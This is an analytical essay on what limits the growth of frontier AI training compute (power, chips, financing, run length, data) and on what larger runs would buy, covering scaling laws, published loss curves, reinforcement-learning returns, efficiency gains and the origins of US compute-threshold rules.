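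Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale data centres take about 2.1 years to build. A large power station takes at least as long. Many developers avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, usually from gas, as xAI did with mobile turbines at Colossus 1. *AI Infrastructure’s Next Phase* (Vincent, 2026) describes "energy-first" projects as part of the industry's current direction. But dedicated power stations still take time to build, as the delays at Meta's Hyperion show.

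Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, thinks power won't be the limit in the United States. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a second-hand summary of his views, he expects gas plants, nuclear restarts and grid upgrades to add 20 GW a year, and logic and memory chips to run out before power does. With Rubin chips, 20 GW would support about 70 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly what the world would buy in 2027 at current growth, but well under half of what it would buy in 2028, so Patel may be right only about the next year or so.

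Local opposition could make power and land harder to get. Seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, and 48% are strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Energy* page. Only 53% oppose a local nuclear plant in the same March survey, and that figure has never passed 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001 (Fortune, 2026).

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 8,512 US adults in January about the reasons. 39% thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment and 4% mostly good, while 38% thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs and 6% mostly good. People were more positive about local jobs and tax revenue. Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* reports that 67% of those who had heard a lot about data centres thought them bad for energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. Learning more may turn people against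 data centres, but people with one planned nearby are also likely to hear more about them.

Opposition to local data centers seems to be growing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* puts it at 61%, up 12 points from February and March. That implies 49% in the spring, when Gallup found 71%, so the level depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question. The rise within Annenberg's survey is therefore better evidence than the level in either poll.

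New York and Texas have paused permits for large data centres. Texas matters more, because Abilene, several other Stargate sites and Google's Goodnight are there. A pause on new permits probably has little effect on sites already under construction. Since a gigawatt site takes two years to build, the effect would show from late 2028, and companies could avoid some of it by building in other states or abroad.

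### Money

The leading developers' computing power can't grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips for long. If the five largest kept quadrupling theirs every year while the supply grew 2.5-fold, they would need every chip by early 2028. In May, Epoch AI calculated that if OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples, their share reaches about 80% within five years.

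Once that room runs out, the leading developers together can grow only as fast as the total, and faster growth in the total costs a lot of money:

**growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar**

Performance per dollar improves about 1.49-fold a year, so fourfold annual growth in compute would require spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI says spending would have to more than double each year. AI capital spending may be about $1 trillion in 2027, nearly 1% of world output. If it doubled every year from there, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. If it grew 2.7-fold a year, it would reach $19 trillion, about a sixth of current annual world output. Epoch AI thinks this kind of growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

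Growth of 2.5-fold is much easier to pay for. It needs spending to rise about 1.7-fold a year, as fast as the largest cloud and internet companies have been raising theirs. But even at that rate, their spending is growing faster than their income. In June Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings.

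Nesov had already argued in *Slowdown After 2028* that growth would slow from about the same time. He calculated that the raw speed of the largest training system would grow about 160-fold from GPT-4's cluster in 2022 to Abilene in 2026, or 3.55-fold a year.

If spending levelled off at the end of 2026, better chips would still raise the computing power sold by about half each year. Total sales would reach 300 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029 instead of 2028. A fall in spending would slow growth much more.

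The evidence on whether lenders will fund the next few years of growth is more encouraging. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines the $50 billion building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Other companies have since borrowed nearly the full $50 billion to build the facilities Anthropic will use.

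Most of the debt pays for more than 1 GW of Google's chips. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can sell the chips to recover money. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, covers any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

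The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. Broadcom's guarantee accounts for only part of that gap, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first.

The arrangement for the buildings is similar. Developers borrowed another $15.2 billion for five sites with 1.43 GW of IT power. Fluidstack will rent them on Anthropic's behalf, and Google will bear some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

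Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The best support for this is the $4.5 billion lent without guarantees, since those lenders were relying on Anthropic and the resale value of the chips. But that was only 13% of the money for chips, and the guarantees on the rest moved much of the risk to Broadcom and Google. Both companies profit when more of these chips go into use, but neither can take on unlimited risk.

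Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to extend the scheme to more than 20 GW by 2028. At the same price, that would cost up to $700 billion, 20 times as much as the first deal. So the case study is good evidence that money is available for now, but much weaker evidence that spending could double every year from $1 trillion.

Some people in the industry already see capital as the main bottleneck. The Information makes this argument in its introduction to a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. It cites an estimate by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of data center capacity can cost up to $50 billion. This figure is realistic, since Anthropic's deals come to about $45 billion per gigawatt for chips and buildings. Smaller cloud companies like these have much less cash than Google or Microsoft and may well run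 short of money first.

### Time

Training runs have been using more chips and lasting longer. The training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

The case for a limit comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date. If it starts early, it has more time to train, but it commits itself to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L provides:

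**useful compute ∝ L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g**

Epoch AI later estimated that training methods improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35-fold. Together these give g = 1.4 a year, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. At that length, starting a month earlier adds about 12% to the training time but means using chips and methods that are about 12% worse. On the past trend, runs would reach the limit in May 2027, though the date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029.

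Faster progress shortens the best length for a training run. If methods improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the limit would be 5.7 months. Companies can partly avoid the trade-off by adding new chips during a run. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which a company does this as its budget grows but keeps its original training method. With their 2022 growth rates, the best length in that case was 10.2 months.

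Developers don't seem to plan this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested the theory on 95 past runs and found that the average run used a chip design 2.5 years old. Runs on better chips were not consistently shorter, although the theory predicts they should be. New chips arrive only every year or two, so waiting a month usually brings no improvement. Companies also keep using their chips after a run ends, so buying many chips for a short run costs less than the theory assumes.

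That last point is a reason for even shorter runs, and none in the data lasted longer than six months. Sevilla replied that developers mostly weigh the benefit of a better model against the disadvantage of releasing it late, but that he still expected about a year to be the practical maximum. The formula poorly describes how companies decide, but its answer is a reasonable upper limit on run length. Extending a 90-day run to 8.6 months would give 2.9 times as much compute from the same chips, but a company can make that gain only once.

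The time needed to prepare for a run could also slow growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. A company can rent $30 million of computing almost at once, but buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about six months and building a very large data centre takes two to three years. Spending around $300 billion would require the industry to build new chip factories.

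Investors can't be sure that a much larger investment will pay off, so they prefer to expand in steps and see what each one earns. As the steps take longer, growth slows. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI, which would have reached a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030 if the trend at the time had continued. Longer lead times would delay that until about 2035.

The argument depends on investors waiting for results, and so far many haven't. Anthropic signed contracts for 14.8 GW in 11 months, long before most of that capacity could bring in revenue. The article assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, while Epoch AI's *Data Insights* now puts growth in the company's compute spending at threefold. Builders can also move faster than usual, as xAI did when it built the first phase of Colossus 1 in 122 days. Lead times may still slow growth once companies need new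 chip factories. But the argument is about a company's total compute, so the company could keep its largest training runs growing for a year or two by giving them a bigger share of it.

### Data

Larger pretraining runs want more text, but the amount grows more slowly than the compute. The best results come from increasing parameters and training tokens together. If a model should have r tokens for each active parameter, the usual formula becomes:

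**training compute = 6 × tokens² / r**

A run with 100 times the compute therefore needs 10 times the data. Nesov assumes that developers have at most 200 trillion tokens of unique data, perhaps half of it text, and that a typical mixture-of-experts model should be trained on 120 tokens per active parameter. On these assumptions, the data run short at 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, only four times Grok 4's training compute. With 60 tokens per parameter, the ratio in his revised estimate for the Opus 4 series, they run short at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

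Beyond that point a developer can train on the same data more than once, or use a larger model than would otherwise be best. Nesov assumes an even split between the two. His original projection for 2028 was a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP on a model that activates one in thirty of its parameters for each token. Models this sparse are best trained on more data, and he uses 240 tokens per active parameter. With unlimited data, the model would have 3.7 trillion active parameters and train on 900 trillion tokens. With only 200 trillion tokens, the run would have too little data by a factor of 4.5. He more than doubles the model's size, to 7.9 trillion active parameters, and trains it on the data 2.1 times, which keeps the run at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

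Each remedy has a drawback. A larger model costs more to run for every customer, and repeated text eventually teaches a model less than new text does. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same data up to four times was nearly as good as using fresh data, but the benefit faded after that. Their models had at most 9 billion parameters, so nobody can be sure the result holds for models hundreds of times larger. If it does, Nesov's projections stay just within the four-pass limit, reaching 3.9 passes in 2031.

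His 200 trillion tokens is also an assumption, and it is lower than Epoch AI's 2024 estimate. Epoch AI put the indexed web at about 500 trillion words, growing by half by 2030, and suggested that images, video and audio might triple the supply. A word is usually a little more than one token, but much of the web is too poor in quality to be worth training on. The size of run that the data can support grows with the square of the supply, so with 600 trillion usable tokens, the shortage would begin at 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁷.

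Developers can also have models write new training data, or put more of the compute into reinforcement learning, which needs tasks that can be graded reliably more than it needs text. Good tasks may run short too, and companies disclose too little to show how close they are to running out.

### Which limits come first?

The table shows what a training run 10 or 100 times the size of Grok 4's would need. The figures are based on 8-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation, $2 an hour for an H100 and 120 tokens per active parameter. They also treat all the compute as pretraining, so a run with heavy reinforcement learning would need less data than the table shows.

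| | 10 times Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁷ FLOP) | 100 times Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁸ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents for 90 days | 0.8 million | 8 million |
| H100-equivalents for 8.6 months | 0.3 million | 2.8 million |
| Power for the 90-day run, Blackwell to Rubin | 0.7 to 0.2 GW | 7 to 2.3 GW |
| Cost at current prices | $3.5 billion | $35 billion |
| Unique tokens wanted | 320 trillion | 1,000 trillion |

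For the tenfold run, chips are the tightest limit. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had twice as many as the 90-day run needs, but chips used for the run can't serve customers or carry out experiments, and the memory shortage makes replacements hard to buy. Data is the second limit, but the shortage is mild and repeating the data a few times would cover it. Time is third, since a company short of chips can lengthen the run. Power and money are the loosest limits. Colossus 2 alone could power the run, and $3.5 billion is less than a tenth of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. None of these limits would stop a leading company that wanted to do the run.

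A run 100 times larger than today's is harder because the company also needs chips for other work. If the run gets a fifth of the company's chips for 90 days, the company must have about 40 million H100-equivalents. Even if Rubin chips supplied all of that computing power, they would need about 11 GW and cost something like $500 billion.

Power is probably the tightest limit, because no developer is known to have even half of what the run would need today, and permits are getting harder to obtain. Chips are a close second. The forty million needed would be 13% of all chips sold by the end of 2028 at current growth, about the share OpenAI had in 2025. Money is third, since Anthropic has already signed contracts worth $517 billion, though it needs enough revenue to pay for them. Data are fourth. On Nesov's assumptions, the run would have a fifth of the data it needs, so it would train a model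 2.2 times larger than ideal and pass through the data 2.2 times. Time is last again, because a longer run would cut the number of chips needed by almost two thirds.

On these figures, a leading company could start a run 100 times the size of Grok 4's around the end of 2028, or about a year later if spending levels off. The delay would be longer if more states followed Texas and New York. If AI revenue stopped growing, money would become the tightest limit, because lenders expect to be repaid from that revenue.

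## What would 10 or 100 times more compute buy?

A company that can afford a training run 10 times larger than its last one has to judge whether the better model would be worth the money. Researchers can predict fairly well how much a model's predictions of text will improve with extra pretraining compute, but they are much worse at predicting what the model will be able to do.

### Scaling laws

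At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, averaged over text it was not trained on. With natural logarithms, a model that always assigned the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

No model can reach a loss of zero, because nobody can fully predict what people write. A scaling law describes how the loss approaches its floor as compute grows:

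**loss = E + A / C^α**

Here C is training compute and E is the floor. Researchers estimate E, A and α by training a series of smaller models. Only the second part of the formula shrinks as compute grows, and each tenfold increase shrinks it by the same proportion.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a law of this kind to more than 400 models. Their law has separate terms for parameters and training tokens, but if a developer balances the two well, it reduces to the formula above with E = 1.69 and α of about 0.15. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. The table applies this to the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for Grok 4.

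| Training compute | Multiple of Grok 4 | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 | 0.085 | 1.775 | |
| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 10 | 0.060 | 1.750 | 0.025 |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 100 | 0.042 | 1.732 | 0.018 |

Going from 10 to 100 times today's compute takes ten times as much extra compute as going from today's level to 10 times, and it improves the model less. A likely reason is that a model learns the most common patterns first, and the rarer patterns it learns later each help it predict fewer tokens.

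The numbers are only illustrative, because Grok 4's run was far larger than any in the DeepMind data. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted part of that data in 2024, they got a floor of 1.82, higher than every loss in the table. The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of new text, which a run 100 times the size of Grok 4's probably wouldn't have.

Measurements from real runs show the same pattern. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the AI start-up Magic, reports four runs, each roughly ten times larger than the last. Loss on private code fell from 0.246 to 0.222, 0.202 and then 0.194 bits per byte, a unit that doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens. The last step reduced loss by only 0.008, compared with 0.020 for the step before. Part of the difference is that the earlier step was a 14-fold increase, but even after adjusting for that, the gain more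 than halved. The gains shrank faster than the DeepMind formula predicts, though four runs are too few to say much about the exact shape of the curve.

A small drop in loss can bring a large gain in performance. Magic's largest model had a 9% lower loss on mathematical reasoning than its next largest. After a short round of reinforcement learning (RL), the larger model solved 72% of the problems in a private competition mathematics test, and the smaller one solved 31%. Magic sets RL compute as a share of pretraining compute, so the larger model may have had more of both.

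One reason for such jumps is that small error rates compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step solution without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time.

### The published loss records

OpenAI published its models' losses on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most of what AI models can do comes from training them to predict text, so the best way to track progress is to measure how well they predict it. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) puts GPT-3.5 at a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and GPT-6.2 Astra gives it 47%.

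Pachocki links these levels to abilities. At GPT-3.5's level, models could hold a fluent conversation, and at GPT-4's they could usefully reason step by step. Below 0.8, they made large advances in computer security and mathematics. According to KIberblick, he says that after OpenAI switched to a model at around 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He expects equally important abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know which.

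People worked out all these connections between loss and abilities afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A developer planning a run 10 times larger can therefore forecast its loss but has to wait to find out which abilities the model will have at that loss.

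Most of the recent fall in OpenAI's loss happened in less than a year. Mowshowitz notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and says the improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's 13 models, leaving out the unreleased one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the method of fitting the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of roughly 4 to 10 times.

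Starting from the 0.732 of its unreleased model, OpenAI would reach Pachocki's window of 0.70 to 0.68 in two and a half to four months at the new rate. At the old rate, it would take one and a half to two and a half years.

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, in the article where Kaplan discussed the size of its training runs. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR finds the change less clear than at OpenAI, according to Techkoll. The two companies measured loss on different data, so the curves don't show whose models predict text better.

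### Why did OpenAI's loss start falling faster?

If compute grows at a steady rate and methods stay the same, a scaling law predicts that loss will fall more and more slowly. So in 2026 OpenAI must have used much more compute, found better methods, or both, unless the measurements are misleading.

gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI was catching up. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers found improvements and its stock of chips grew. Around March 2026 it finished the model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Several larger runs could then follow quickly. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 came five to six months after Spud, enough time for a large run of three or four months.

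The comparison with Anthropic supports this account. METR notes that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, as one would expect if only OpenAI had a backlog. Mowshowitz also observes that GPT-5.5 has a similar loss to GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025, so for a long time OpenAI's newer models were no better at predicting text. If catching up is the main explanation, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its stored improvements and spare chips.

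Catching up could involve any mix of more compute and better methods, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the training compute figures needed to tell how much each contributed. Better methods alone can have a very large effect. Magic estimates that its September 2026 training recipe is 505 times as compute-efficient as the one it used in late 2024. But the earlier recipe was well behind the leading open models, so some of that gain came from catching up to them.

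AI systems may also have sped up the research itself, which is how METR explains most of Anthropic's faster progress. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread running since 2024, offers a different explanation. On a public index of model capabilities, OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, because AI agents were too weak at the time. The usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic may simply have adopted later.

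This argument can't explain OpenAI's loss, since reinforcement learning hardly affects it. Anthropic also used AI heavily in its research during 2026, but its loss curve bent much less than OpenAI's, which is some evidence that AI assistance wasn't the main cause of OpenAI's bend.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but reports that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a new way of dividing text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so this change could have hidden some of the progress before 2026, but it wouldn't explain a sudden fall two years later. The choice of data could matter more. OpenAI measured only code, and if a company puts more effort into code, its models' loss will fall faster on code than on other text.

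OpenAI probably mostly caught up, using both larger runs and methods it had been unable to apply earlier. AI assistance probably helped somewhat. The new rate is therefore a poor guide to what the next tenfold increase in compute will bring.

### What loss misses

Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which happens afterwards. OpenAI's models show that loss can therefore miss large gains in capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The score of 149 matches o3's result on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite having a lower loss than o3. If all three scores come from that index, heavier pretraining added 10 points to GPT-4o's score, while reinforcement learning added 22.

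Measures of what models can do also began improving faster at a different time than OpenAI's loss did. The best score on the public Epoch Capabilities Index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, according to Epoch AI, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat then, and when it began falling quickly in 2026, the index showed no matching change.

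Three METR researchers proposed a reason in a 5 December note, which METR describes as less reviewed than its usual reports. They think models differ in how well they use extra output, the text they write while working on a problem. As Techkoll explains, a model can improve at this without much change in its loss, and models can write as much as is useful in the tests behind the capability indices. If OpenAI's progress came mainly from better use of output in 2024 and 2025 and from better pretraining in 2026, the indices could have risen steadily throughout.

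Results from restricted tests fit this idea. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four capability measures when reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times, and a program often grades the attempts. Training then makes the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing because no attempt is better than another, so tasks have to be difficult but not impossible.

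Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute for each piece of feedback. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, while in reinforcement learning it may get one score for an attempt of 10,000 tokens. Suppose a model with 450 billion active parameters makes 16 attempts of that length at a task and then trains on all of them. At two FLOP per active parameter to generate each token and six to train on it, this round takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A budget of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover about 170 million such rounds, which is one reason good tasks could run short.

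Researchers have proposed two formulas for the returns. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses an S-shaped curve:

**pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)**

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For a model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 80% and a B of 1, raising compute from a tenth of C_mid to C_mid adds about 25 percentage points. The next tenfold increase adds about another 25, and the one after that only about 5.

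The second formula has no ceiling, and every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the pass rate. It can't hold forever, because no pass rate can exceed 100%, but it may hold over the range that companies care about. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested both formulas and found that they fitted existing results almost equally well. The ceiling usually appears so late in training that most runs with limited compute don't reach it. In mathematics, predictions were very reliable up to about twice the compute, but they were less reliable in coding and planning.

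A forecast that works for a doubling of compute is weak evidence about a run 10 or 100 times larger. The performance ceiling for reinforcement learning can also change. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that several studies found reinforcement learning levels off far lower on small models than on larger models that train for longer. Better pretraining can therefore raise the returns to reinforcement learning, and harder tasks give a model more to learn once it has mastered the old ones.

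While reinforcement learning took a small share of a training run's compute, developers could expand it without adding much to the total. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the run's total compute by 5.5.

### Compute efficiency

Better methods and data let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers express this gain as a multiple. If a new method needs a third of the compute, it is three times as efficient, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with it performs as well as a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old method.

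Epoch AI's usual estimate is that compute efficiency improves about threefold a year. An essay in its newsletter warns against putting much trust in any one number, since the error ranges of published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Researchers need the training compute, ability and release date of many models, but companies often keep the training compute secret. Trend lines fitted to a handful of models have given results as absurd as 30,000-fold a year. Other estimates falsely assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, and correcting for this could greatly change the result. None of the estimates fully covers reinforcement learning. The essay's guess, which counts all training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold.

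The table uses these rates to estimate roughly what a larger run is worth, measured by how long a developer would have to wait for better methods to bring the same gain.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Wait to match 10 times the compute | Wait to match 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 14 months |

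If efficiency improves three- to tenfold a year, a run 10 times larger puts a developer one or two years further ahead than it would be through better methods alone, which is a large but temporary advantage in this industry.

The table assumes that methods would improve just as quickly if training runs stopped growing. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT cast doubt on this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, and the gap kept widening with scale. A better balance between parameters and training data, the subject of the 2022 DeepMind work, made no difference at 10²⁰ FLOP but brought a gain of about tenfold or more in the largest runs.

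Allowing for the actual growth in compute, the MIT researchers estimated that methods became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, a gain of 3.5-fold a year. Forethought reports that with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain was only 155-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, and almost all of it came from the switch to transformers. At that slower rate, matching a tenfold increase in compute through better methods would take more than three and a half years.

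The largest experiments in the MIT work used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger, so the exact figures are uncertain. The researchers also left out improvements in training data, which account for much of the progress, according to Epoch AI's essay. For example, a small model can be trained on a larger one's output instead of raw web text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the compute.

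Magic's results suggest that large efficiency gains are still available. By the company's own measurements, it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about 50 times less compute. The run used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of what GPT-3 took, and cost around $500,000. The compute saving ranged from 45-fold on research papers to 127-fold on mathematical reasoning. It was 15-fold against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra on the same mathematics test.

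Magic took sensible precautions by testing on private code and recent papers, removing matching text from its training data and having another company check the rival models' scores. But it chose training data to favour coding and AI research over subjects such as local news and sport, so part of the gain comes from specialisation. The comparison covers only open-weight models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their base models. The results show how far ahead of published methods a small company can get, but not whether it has passed the leading laboratories.

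### Efficiency can replace larger runs or justify them

A developer who wants a model of a given quality can use better methods to train it with less compute. Epoch AI's essay notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Anthropic stayed at the frontier in 2026 while keeping most of its runs within 10²⁶ FLOP.

A developer who wants the best possible model, however, has a reason to use more compute as methods improve, because each unit becomes more valuable. Magic, for example, matched DeepSeek for half a million dollars, then spent about $4 million on a run ten times larger. The resulting model beat every open base model Magic tested.

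The incentive is stronger when the gains from a method grow with scale. In the MIT comparison, switching from LSTMs to transformers at 10¹⁵ FLOP was equivalent to using 6.3 times as much compute. With 30 times the compute, the gain from switching was about four times as large, so matching the larger transformer run with an LSTM would take more than 120 times as much compute as matching the smaller one. Magic found that many changes that help tiny models don't help big ones, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that some reinforcement learning methods that win at small scale lose at large scale. Developers therefore need some larger runs to find out which methods work at scale.

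The effect of scale on yearly progress is less certain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a company that moves from 10²⁵ FLOP to 3 × 10²⁵ in a year. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so its efficiency appears to have risen about 3.3-fold. At last year's scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the new methods would have matched the old ones running on 2.5 × 10²⁵, a 2.5-fold gain. Growth in compute therefore inflated the estimate, but not by much. The effect looks larger in the MIT figures because they compare designs across eight years of growth. If Davidson is right about how companies measure efficiency, they could keep improving quickly for a while without larger runs, though a long halt would probably slow them more.

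### Do the returns run out?

Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that cheap models will catch up with expensive ones. As loss approaches its floor, each extra unit of compute reduces it less, while better methods spread and help everyone. Under the 2022 DeepMind formula, if one developer uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and another uses 100 times as much, their losses differ by 0.043. If methods then become 100 times as efficient for both, the difference shrinks to 0.021. On this view, the lead a company gets from a $35 billion run will matter less and less.

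The conclusion depends on how differences in loss translate into ability. The larger model's loss above the floor is still half the smaller model's, and if relative ability depends on that ratio, the lead hasn't shrunk. According to KIberblick, Pachocki concedes that nobody knows where the floor is, and that close to it small improvements could correspond to large leaps in ability. The argument also assumes that methods spread between developers, but leading companies now publish few of theirs. If a method's benefits grow with scale, a developer with more compute also gains more from using it than its rivals do.

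In 2025, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker studied what would happen if compute growth slowed, and reached a more worrying conclusion for developers. They used METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Both compute and time horizons had grown at steady rates since 2019. In their model, compute also drives the discovery of better methods, so slower compute growth slows progress in time horizons proportionally. Using OpenAI's compute projections at the time, they calculated that models would reliably complete month-long tasks seven years later than if the earlier trend had continued.

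Time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, according to METR. If growth in compute fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the doubling time would lengthen to about 6.3 months under the same proportional rule. Time horizons would then grow almost fourfold a year instead of tenfold, which is still very fast.

The rule leaves out the possibility that AI systems take over enough research to speed up progress without more chips. In 2026, time horizons grew faster than before, although the largest known training run may not have grown at all. This is hard to interpret because companies' total compute, including what they use for experiments, kept growing quickly, and that may matter more for finding better methods than the size of the largest run.

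Faster progress on tests may also be less useful in ordinary work than it appears. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts of time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from capability scores were 33 times longer than those OpenAI's models managed, and 41 times longer than Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, and real projects differ from tests, so this doesn't show that larger runs have stopped being worthwhile. But a company considering a $35 billion run shouldn't estimate the model's earnings from test scores alone.

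## Do compute thresholds still pick out the models that matter?

Several laws set a threshold for training compute and place extra duties on developers whose AI models exceed it. This works if training compute is a good guide to how dangerous a model could be. Better methods and heavy reinforcement learning have made it a less reliable guide than it was when legislators chose the thresholds.

### The rules so far

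President Biden set the first US threshold by executive order in October 2023. Companies had to tell the government about any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, presumably because a specialised model could help someone design a pathogen with far less compute. Companies also had to report any cluster in a single data centre that could in theory reach 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

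President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A month later xAI released Grok-3, the first model estimated to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

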